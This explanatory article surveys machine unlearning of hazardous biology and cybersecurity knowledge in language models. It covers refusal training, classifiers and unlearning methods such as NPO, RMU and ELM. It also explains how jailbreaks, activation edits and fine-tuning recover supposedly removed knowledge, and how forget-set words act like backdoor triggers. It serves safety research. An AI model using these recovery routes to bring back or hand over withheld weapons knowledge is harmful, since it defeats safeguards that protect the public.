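# Unlearning hazardous capabilities from language models: measurable objectives and tests of adversarial robustness

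## What does it mean to remove a dangerous capability from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. The training software adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next word more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model can complete "The capital of France is" correctly, explain how a vaccine works, or find a mistake in a program. The ability to answer questions about vaccines is spread across many weights that also help produce answers about other things, so there is no separate entry for vaccines that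 a developer could find and delete.

Language models learn dangerous knowledge from their training text, which includes journals and websites that discuss how viruses spread and how software fails. A model that can help a virologist or a security engineer can probably also help someone who intends harm. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities but keeps the rest.

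Developers now assign formal hazard levels to their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the same model "High" in biology and chemistry, a precautionary rating for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as "CB-1", meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, but judges that it does not reach the company's higher threshold.

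### Refusing, filtering and unlearning

The usual protection is refusal training, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, called the primary safeguard. After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to decline dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds to a request without trying to change what it is able to answer.

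A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, and OpenAI, which trains its models to refuse, treats it that way in its own testing. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and Astra got 55.78% of them right, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. Some of the misses were refusals, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. This gave an upper bound of 63.11% on what the model could do.

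Filters are separate programs, usually called classifiers, that check a model's requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They don't change the model itself, so the knowledge stays in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Because both forms are the same model, Fable's weights must still contain whatever those tasks require.

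Unlearning changes a model's weights, as refusal training does, but it aims to remove dangerous knowledge rather than teach the model to withhold it. Two well-known methods are RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, and NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which makes unwanted answers less probable. A developer could also pursue the same aim by filtering dangerous texts out of the training data before pretraining starts. OpenAI's summary of its approach to cyber misuse lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats, but not unlearning.

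### The case for taking the knowledge out

Refusal training has a well-documented vulnerability to adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list many kinds in *Position*, a paper on why security research on language models has made so little progress. Some use role play or social engineering, some spread the request over a long conversation, and some append strings that look like gibberish.

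Better training helps models resist jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI chose itself, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and a real attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

Li and colleagues argue that unlearned models have "higher inherent safety" because even a jailbroken model can't provide hazardous knowledge it lacks. A model that has the knowledge but is trained to refuse might still provide it in response to the right prompt. Rando and colleagues, who are pessimistic about most of the field, give the same reason for studying models that resist harmful retraining, arguing that attacks cannot succeed where the knowledge is missing.

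The argument for removal is attractive because the defender doesn't have to foresee the attack. Refusal training and filters both depend on recognising a dangerous request however it is worded, and it can be worded in endless ways. Whether a capability is absent depends only on the model, so its absence would also protect against prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model may not remove the capability that depends on it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that even after a perfect removal, a model may rebuild a capability by recombining harmless knowledge that the developer meant to keep. For example, if a developer removes a particular route for making a chemical, the model still has general chemistry, which might be enough to find that route again or to find another one. Removing the capability therefore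 requires both that the knowledge be missing and that the model be unable to recover the capability by reasoning from what remains. The second condition presumably gets harder to meet as models get better at reasoning.

Unlearning also has a drawback that refusals and filters mostly avoid. Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, and Li and colleagues concede that removing it, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. Developers in 2026 have adopted something like this two-tier system. OpenAI plans to open Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. But the tiers differ in their safeguards and access rules, as with Fable and Mythos, and lifting a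 safeguard for a trusted customer is much easier than restoring knowledge that has been removed from the model.

### A standard that fits one document and not a topic

Unlearning began as an answer to a privacy problem. Under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to delete their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a model that has already memorised it. The original task was to remove the influence of one data point, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that never trained on that point. Rando and colleagues trace this exact definition to work by Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021.

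In symbols, let $D$ be the training data, $x$ the point to remove, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The requirement is

$$U(A(D), x) \approx A(D \setminus \{x\}),$$

where $D \setminus \{x\}$ is the training data without $x$, and $\approx$ means that the two sides follow the same probability distribution. The definition has to compare distributions because training involves chance, in the random starting weights for instance, so that even two honest runs on identical data end in slightly different models. The right-hand side is the never-trained reference model, and the whole requirement goes by the name of retrain equivalence.

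This standard works well for a single data point. Suppose a company trains a program to sort photographs on 50,000 labelled pictures, and one person wants their picture removed. The company knows which picture it is, so it can delete the file and train again, which meets the standard by construction. It can then judge any method that needs less computation by comparing the result with the retrained program.

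When $x$ is a topic such as bioweapons, the expression $D \setminus \{\text{bioweapons}\}$ has no clear meaning, because nobody has a list of the data points that make up the topic. Training data repeat the same content in copies, near-copies, summaries and passing remarks, and developers rarely publish the data for others to search. Rando and colleagues point out that a model might know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from encyclopedia pages and reviews, without having trained on the books. Similarly, a model can learn a dangerous fact about a pathogen from other sources even if the paper that first reported it is deleted from the training data.

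The topic also has no clear boundary. Experts could disagree about where, between a school biology lesson and a weapons manual, texts become dangerous. Drawing the line too narrowly leaves hazardous material in the model, but widening it too far removes virology that vaccine researchers need. Even with an agreed boundary, building the reference model would mean repeating a training run that can cost millions of dollars.

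Even with a perfect list, retrain equivalence would address only the influence of data, whereas safety depends on what the model can do. Barez and colleagues distinguish data removal from capability control, and they consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable data points. A model that never trained on any text about weapons but could work out something dangerous from ordinary biology would satisfy retrain equivalence and still be a hazard. Retrain equivalence is therefore the best available account of removing data, but only a partial account of removing a capability.

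Researchers use two samples of text, a forget set whose content the developer wants to remove and a retain set whose content the model must keep. Barez and colleagues say the changed system should neither show nor retain the knowledge and behaviours in the forget set, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same.

A developer can use a forget set to specify a dangerous capability, but the set is a collection of examples rather than a complete list of what must be removed. The developer relies on removal spreading from the examples to the rest of the topic and stopping before it reaches neighbouring subjects. This is hard for bioweapons because virology is closely related and is also what the developer most wants to keep. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote WMDP, their multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They focused on offensive knowledge, reasoning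 that unlearning defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could interfere with beneficial uses.

### Who is trying to get it back

Whether a removal counts as successful depends on what someone trying to undo it can do, and attackers differ widely in their access to the model.

A chatbot subscriber has black-box access to the model, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with this access uses adversarial prompts, and can read each answer, rephrase the question and try again.

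Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer has white-box access. They can read and overwrite the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer, while it runs. If the model still contains the hazardous knowledge but doesn't output it, they may be able to find it in the activations.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, as when a law firm trains a downloaded model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. An attacker can do the same with other texts. Rando and colleagues observe that earlier research on attacks never allowed this. The strongest attacker of an image classifier could inspect the weights but not alter them, since altering them would make it trivial to ruin the classifier. An attacker of a language model, by contrast, wants a particular piece of information and doesn't mind if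 the rest of the model gets worse. Barez and colleagues cite published work that extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge from models at each of these levels of access.

When users can reach a model only through its developer's interface, as with Astra or Opus 5.5, prompts are the constant threat. An attacker would need inside access or stolen weights to read or alter activations, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's stored weights and restricts access to them. Fine-tuning also becomes a threat if the developer sells it as a service, where customers upload training examples but never see the weights. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider of such a service apply unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model, to remove anything harmful the customer added.

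Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is exposed to all of these attackers at once, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone running the model can leave out the filters. Refusal training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Unlearning could therefore help most when the weights are public, though it also faces the strongest attacks there.

The literature does not fully agree on how much protection unlearning was meant to provide. Rando and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, describe it as having emerged as a white-box protection against any adversary. Li and colleagues proposed their own method more narrowly, mainly for providers of closed models facing attackers who write adversarial prompts or fine-tune through the provider's interface. If someone recovers the knowledge by retraining downloaded weights, the broad claim is refuted, but the narrow one could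 still hold because customers of a closed model cannot download its weights.

Even perfect removal gives limited protection against an attacker who can train the model's weights. Li and colleagues note that users can put hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning after a developer has filtered it out of the training data, and the same must hold for an unlearned model. Even a reference model that was never trained on the hazardous material would learn it if an attacker had the texts and trained the model on them. At most, removal can force attackers to find the knowledge themselves and do all the training needed to teach it to the model.

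## How do unlearning methods work?

Nearly all unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. The developer writes a formula, called a loss, that gives a low number when the model behaves as it should. Gradient descent then changes the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. An unlearning loss usually has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

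Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. The forget term is high while the model still performs well on the forget set, the retain term is high if the model gets worse on the retain set, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set how much each term counts. Methods differ mostly in the forget term.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. This loss is near zero when the model is almost certain of the right answer, and grows as the answer becomes less probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set:

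$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

$D_f$ is the forget set and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Lowering this loss makes the forget-set answers less probable. The idea is that if the model learned a text by training on it, training in the opposite direction should undo that learning.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed how badly this can go using TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining, so researchers can easily make a reference model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, by fine-tuning another copy without them. TOFU scores forgetting with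 a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from the reference model's. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference, as meaningful forgetting.

Under gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero. The forgetting score rose briefly and then fell too, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't resemble one that was never trained on the authors it is meant to forget. When the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, the score peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply, even with a retain term. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in the best time to stop.

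The collapse happens because the logarithm in the loss has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion. The training steps don't shrink after the model has forgotten the answer, and they change weights that its other abilities also depend on. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

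Gradient ascent also doesn't retrace the path that training took. In their survey of these methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that it starts a new path from the finished weights and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. This is plausible because the model was originally trained on the forget texts mixed with many others, when its weights were different, and later training built on what it learned from them. Gradient ascent can therefore ruin a model without removing the targeted knowledge.

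### NPO: gradient ascent with a brake

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to fix the runaway steps. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model, which stays frozen, and let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

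The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number. The important change is the 1 inside the logarithm, which keeps the loss from falling below zero. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the loss, and there is less and less to gain from making an answer even less likely.

The effect is easiest to see in the individual training steps. For each forget-set answer, NPO takes the step that gradient ascent would take and multiplies it by

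$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta} + 1}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training starts at $r = 1$ and $W = 2/2 = 1$, so NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. When the answer is a hundred thousand times less probable than it was at the start ($r = 10^{-5}$), $W$ is about 0.48. At $r = 10^{-10}$, $r^{\beta}$ is 0.1 and $W = 0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. With a smaller $\beta$, $W$ falls more slowly as the answer becomes less probable. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

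The ratio $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model produces). For an answer of 50 tokens, $r$ reaches $10^{-10}$ once each token has fallen to about 63% of its former probability. NPO can therefore slow unlearning sharply while each token is still fairly likely.

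In the same simple classifier, NPO's distance from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When forgetting 10% of the authors in TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that both passed the 0.05 threshold and kept most of the model's general ability. Reweighting the two terms let it pass at 50% and 90% too. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent but wrong answers in the style of the right ones.

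Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the retain term also improved forgetting. The forgetting score rose as they increased the term's weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts.

TOFU is a fairly easy test, though. The model learned about the invented authors through brief fine-tuning just before the unlearning, and nothing else it knows depends on them. Neither is true of its knowledge of virology. The TOFU results are therefore good evidence that NPO is stable, but much weaker evidence that it can remove a hazardous capability.

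SimNPO, a later variant by Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model. It replaces $r$ with $\bar{p}$, the average probability per token (strictly, the geometric mean), so that long and short answers are on the same scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\,\bar{p}^{\,\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$$

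Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin of zero or more.

### DPO: teaching a refusal instead

NPO is a cut-down version of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a standard way to train assistants on pairs of answers. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer that people prefer and $y_l$ is the one they like less:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

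The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer, $y_w$, gains probability relative to the other answer, $y_l$. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by treating each forget-set answer as a $y_l$ and deleting the term containing $y_w$.

Researchers also use the full DPO loss as an unlearning baseline, with "I don't know" or a similar reply as the preferred answer. This is refusal training, and the model tends to also refuse questions it should still answer. In the TOFU experiments, models trained this way said "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

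DPO is a useful comparison because its benchmark scores are similar to those of methods that aim at removal. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The original model scored 54.4% on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, where guessing would score 25%. One version of DPO lowered this to 27.1% and one version of NPO lowered it to 27.2%, so a reader couldn't tell from these scores alone which model had learned to refuse.

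### RMU: scrambling the activations

Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO change the probabilities of answers. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024, instead changes the model's internal activations.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has an activation vector, a long list of numbers that carries what the model has worked out so far about the token and its context. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce a meaningless vector there whenever the text is hazardous:

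$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left\|M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer in the model being trained, $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the activation at the same layer in the frozen original, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is squared distance. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector drawn before training and $c$ sets the target's length. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on the retain set $D_r$ close to their original values.

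For Zephyr-7B, Huu-Tien and colleagues chose layer 7 and set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200. They trained for 500 steps, with four texts per step, and updated only layers 5, 6 and 7. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the updated layers separately to control how widely the change spreads through the model.

The later layers learned during pretraining to process meaningful activations. After RMU, they receive roughly the same noise for any hazardous text, so the model can't answer. But in a setup like this one, RMU doesn't change the later layers, so any hazardous knowledge they contain remains there.

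#### What the 2024 results were

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues called their method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) and used a direction from expert towards novice instead of a random one. To find it, they prompted the original model with "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a hazardous topic, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation. CUT then pushed activations on forget-set text along this direction.

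CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, the cybersecurity score from 45.8% to 29.2%, and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues also tested LLMU, an earlier method based on gradient ascent. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 59.5%, but it cut the model's MMLU score to 45.2% and its score on a test of conversational ability from 7.33 to 1.00.

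Li and colleagues reported the same pattern for RMU itself, with a large drop on WMDP and MMLU mostly intact. Huu-Tien and colleagues found this too when they ran RMU on Zephyr-7B. The combined biology and cybersecurity score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and the MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 56.8%. So a random target seems to work about as well as one based on the idea of a novice. This suggests that the score drops because the model is disrupted, not because it moves towards what a novice knows.

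CUT greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the hazardous ones, and the overall MMLU figures don't show this damage. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which gave little indication of which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected biology and cybersecurity texts for that purpose, but found that CUT did better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because training on similar text could teach the removed material again.

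Several later methods adjust RMU's target. Adaptive RMU scales $c$ to the size of the original activation on each forget text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the random direction with a vector of +1s and −1s and pushes hardest on the features that matter most to the forget text. Researchers still use both RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines for new methods, as in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

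ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which Gandikota and colleagues proposed in 2024, also contrasts an expert with a novice, but applies the contrast to the model's output. The original model predicts the next word under two prompts, one suggesting expertise in the topic and the other suggesting ignorance of it. ELM then trains the model to shift probability from words that are more likely under the expert prompt to words that are more likely under the novice prompt. Other loss terms preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set and keep its writing fluent when the removed topic comes up, since RMU often produces gibberish there. ELM trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

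### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Huu-Tien and colleagues argue that unlearning does something very similar by accident. The forget set corresponds to the doctored examples, and its words become triggers for the behaviour that the forget term rewards, which in RMU is an activation close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The retain term counteracts the backdoor by keeping the model's behaviour stable on other text, but if the retain texts rarely contain forget-set words, the model learns little about when such words are harmless.

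*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) similarly found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. It found that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations for every token that follows.

If this account is right, a single forget-set word should disrupt an unlearned model's answer to a question unrelated to weapons. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested this by taking ordinary MMLU questions, including one about damage to a facial nerve, and replacing one of the wrong answers with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which is common in the forget set. The right answer stayed in place, so the change shouldn't have made any question harder.

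| Zephyr-7B, % correct | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with one forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| NPO (KL) | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| NPO (MSE) | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 |
| SimNPO (KL) | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 |
| DPO (KL) | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| DPO (MSE) | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 |

KL and MSE are two retain terms, both of which penalise the model for predicting differently from the original on the retain set.

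The original model did slightly better with the virus name in place, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as a symptom of nerve damage. Every unlearned model did worse. RMU's score fell by about nine and a half points, and one version of DPO did no better than guessing. NPO with the KL term fell by more than 26 points to 29.4%, not much above guessing. It scored 43.2% with the other retain term, so the choice of retain term also matters a great deal. These drops did not show up in the ordinary MMLU scores, which were all within five points of the original model's.

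Huu-Tien and colleagues model the trigger word as random noise added to the activations. Under that assumption, they show that the noise carries through to the output, and that more noise makes the answers vary more. They therefore expected a larger $c$ to make RMU more fragile, and in their experiments, accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as $c$ rose.

They also argue that RMU and NPO have much the same effect, because random noise in the activations makes the forget-set answers less probable, which is what NPO does directly. This derivation is weaker because it assumes small noise that averages out to zero, whereas RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one fixed point. The test results are better evidence that the two methods share a flaw.

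Random Noise Augmentation makes the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances by adding a little noise to the original model's activations on retain-set text during unlearning. It raised the score on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3% for RMU and from 29.4% to 48.0% for NPO with the KL term, while WMDP scores rose by less than two points. It doesn't remove any more knowledge, and models trained with it appeared to relearn the hazardous material faster than those trained without it.

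#### Suppression or erasure

The reference model that was never trained on the material is a good guide to how a model should behave after erasure. Someone who had never heard of a virus could still answer a question about the facial nerve that listed the virus among its options, and so should a model that had never read about it. The unlearned models often couldn't, because unlearning had made the virus's name disrupt their answers, which ignorance of the name would not do.

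This alone doesn't prove that the hazardous knowledge is still there, because a model could in principle lose the knowledge and also learn to break down at the mention of it. Huu-Tien and colleagues make the stronger claim that unlearning hides the knowledge behind the trigger without erasing it. If so, a hazardous question that avoids the trigger words should get a better answer than one that uses them. Anyone who can switch off the model's response to the trigger should also be able to recover the knowledge without reteaching it, which makes adversarial prompts and changes to the model's internals plausible attacks.

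When Huu-Tien and colleagues retrained unlearned models on forget-set texts about cybersecurity alone, the models' scores on hazardous biology recovered too. If unlearning had erased the biology knowledge, only texts containing it, or enough to work it out from, could have restored it. Texts about software flaws teach very little virology, so much of the recovered knowledge was probably in the weights all along.

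## How is removal measured, and what do the scores miss?

An unlearned model can score near chance on WMDP and probably still hold the knowledge, so the content of the questions and the way the software scores them both matter. Much unlearning research relies on these scores. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used WMDP or TOFU. They also cite four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, although its creators had warned against this.

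### Questions that stop short of the hazard

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, and WMDP tests only the middle level because a public test on how to build weapons would help people build them. The lowest level is basic knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. The middle level is specialist knowledge, such as expert virology or the reverse engineering of software. The highest level is what they actually want models to lack, such as instructions for making a bioweapon or attacking a power grid.

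Li and colleagues expected that a model that loses the middle level of hazardous knowledge would also lose the highest level. They looked for knowledge that is a precursor, a component or a neighbour of the most hazardous kind. For example, research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones, and someone building a cyberweapon has to understand each of its parts. They tested this expectation on a private set of especially hazardous biology questions, and unlearning lowered performance there too. The result is encouraging, though outsiders can't repeat the test.

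The experts listed the stages of an attack and wrote questions about them. In cybersecurity, the stages run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and in biology and chemistry two more judged whether it was too sensitive to publish. The full set of questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

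The final version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they weren't sure that unlearning chemistry would justify the loss of general ability. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the questions concern finding flaws and preparing to exploit them, and many of these require interpreting code or network traffic. The cybersecurity score therefore probably depends more on skill and less on remembered facts than the biology score does.

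### From four options to a percentage

Each question has four possible answers, labelled A to D. The scoring software gives the model a prompt that contains the question and the options and ends where the answer letter should come. It then counts whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as the answer, even if the model would have written a refusal instead.

Random guessing scores 25% on average. A guesser would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions 95% of the time, and between about 23.1% and 26.9% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In the final WMDP paper, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Both lowered scores are close to chance but still above these ranges.

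Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a public collection of AI tests, instead requires the model to write its chosen letter in a fixed format. A refusal or gibberish presumably counts as a wrong answer, so a model could score far below 25%, and one that knows the answers but refuses to give them could look like one that no longer knows them. Scores from the two methods therefore aren't interchangeable, even though the questions are the same.

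### The recovery fraction

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy to 50%. Whether that is a lot depends on where the model started and how far unlearning had lowered it. The recovery fraction puts the three accuracies together:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The recovered fraction $R$ is calculated from published accuracies and is not a standard measure in the field. It is 0 if the attack recovers nothing and 1 if accuracy returns to its original level. It can be negative if the attack damages the model, or greater than 1 if the attack teaches the model something new. For Zephyr-7B on biology, an attack that reached 50% accuracy would give $R = (50 - 31.2)/(63.7 - 31.2)$, or about 0.58.

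The fraction is much less stable for cybersecurity. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights start at only about 42–44% accuracy on those questions, so even a fall to chance leaves a gap of only 17 to 19 points. For Zephyr-7B after RMU, the gap is 15.8 points, compared with 32.5 for biology. If a trivial change in the prompt shifts accuracy by two points, $R$ moves by about 0.06 for biology and 0.13 for cybersecurity.

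This problem is worse when unlearning is weak. LLMU, the earlier method based on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only 4.5 points, to 39.5%, so the same two-point shift would look like a 44% recovery.

The starting accuracy can also change. Li and colleagues reported 45.8% for the original Yi-34B on cybersecurity in an early version of their paper and 49.7% in the final version, after they had cut the question set from 2,225 to 1,987. A recovery fraction only makes sense when all three accuracies come from the same questions and scoring method, and even then it is a rough guide for cybersecurity.

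### Right answers without the knowledge

Some WMDP questions can be answered without any knowledge of the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, almost 15 points higher than the unlearned Zephyr-7B. An attack that only taught that model to pick the longest option would have a recovery fraction of about 0.46.

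Length is only one clue. A model can also rule out options that sound wrong or don't fit with the others, as people do in exams. O'Brien and colleagues made two reduced question sets to limit this:

- The first has 868 questions. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question.
- The second has 1,076 questions and a different format, called cloze. The model never sees the options together. The software measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own, corrects for length, and picks the most probable. Questions that need the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, had to go.

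The question format affected the results. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data without the hazardous biology, then attacked them by optimising small changes to their activations. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze questions. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

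O'Brien and colleagues also trained some of these models on biology texts that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. They hoped to plant false beliefs, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. Errors shouldn't teach the right answers, so the researchers guess that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

That explanation is speculative, but it matters for any test in which researchers retrain an unlearned model and its score rises, because some of the rise could come from better test-taking. This includes the rise in biology scores after retraining on cybersecurity texts. That result would be stronger evidence if it held on a question set that is harder to game.

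### Low scores without forgetting

A low score can also come from a broken model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a small model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Asked about the jobs of one author's parents, the model wrote "always" over and over. It scored zero on all three of their measures, which counts as perfect forgetting, because any answer far enough from the original one scores well. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a never-trained reference model detects this kind of collapse.

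WMDP has no such reference. A collapsed model that picks the same letter every time will score about 25%, and so will a model that has lost only the hazardous knowledge. Researchers rely on MMLU to tell the two apart, but MMLU is multiple choice too, and a model that can barely hold a conversation can still do fairly well on it. SCRUB, another unlearning method that Li and colleagues tried, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 58.1% to 51.2% on MMLU and from 7.33 to 1.43 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that a language model grades.

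Measures that compare wording can also fail in the other direction, by overstating how much a model has forgotten. Li, Wang and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO which language one of the invented authors writes in. The model still gave the right answer, but in a shorter sentence. The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for overlapping words had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. They explain that a model's probabilities have to add up to one, so when training makes one sentence less likely, others become more likely, and the ones that gain most are often paraphrases.

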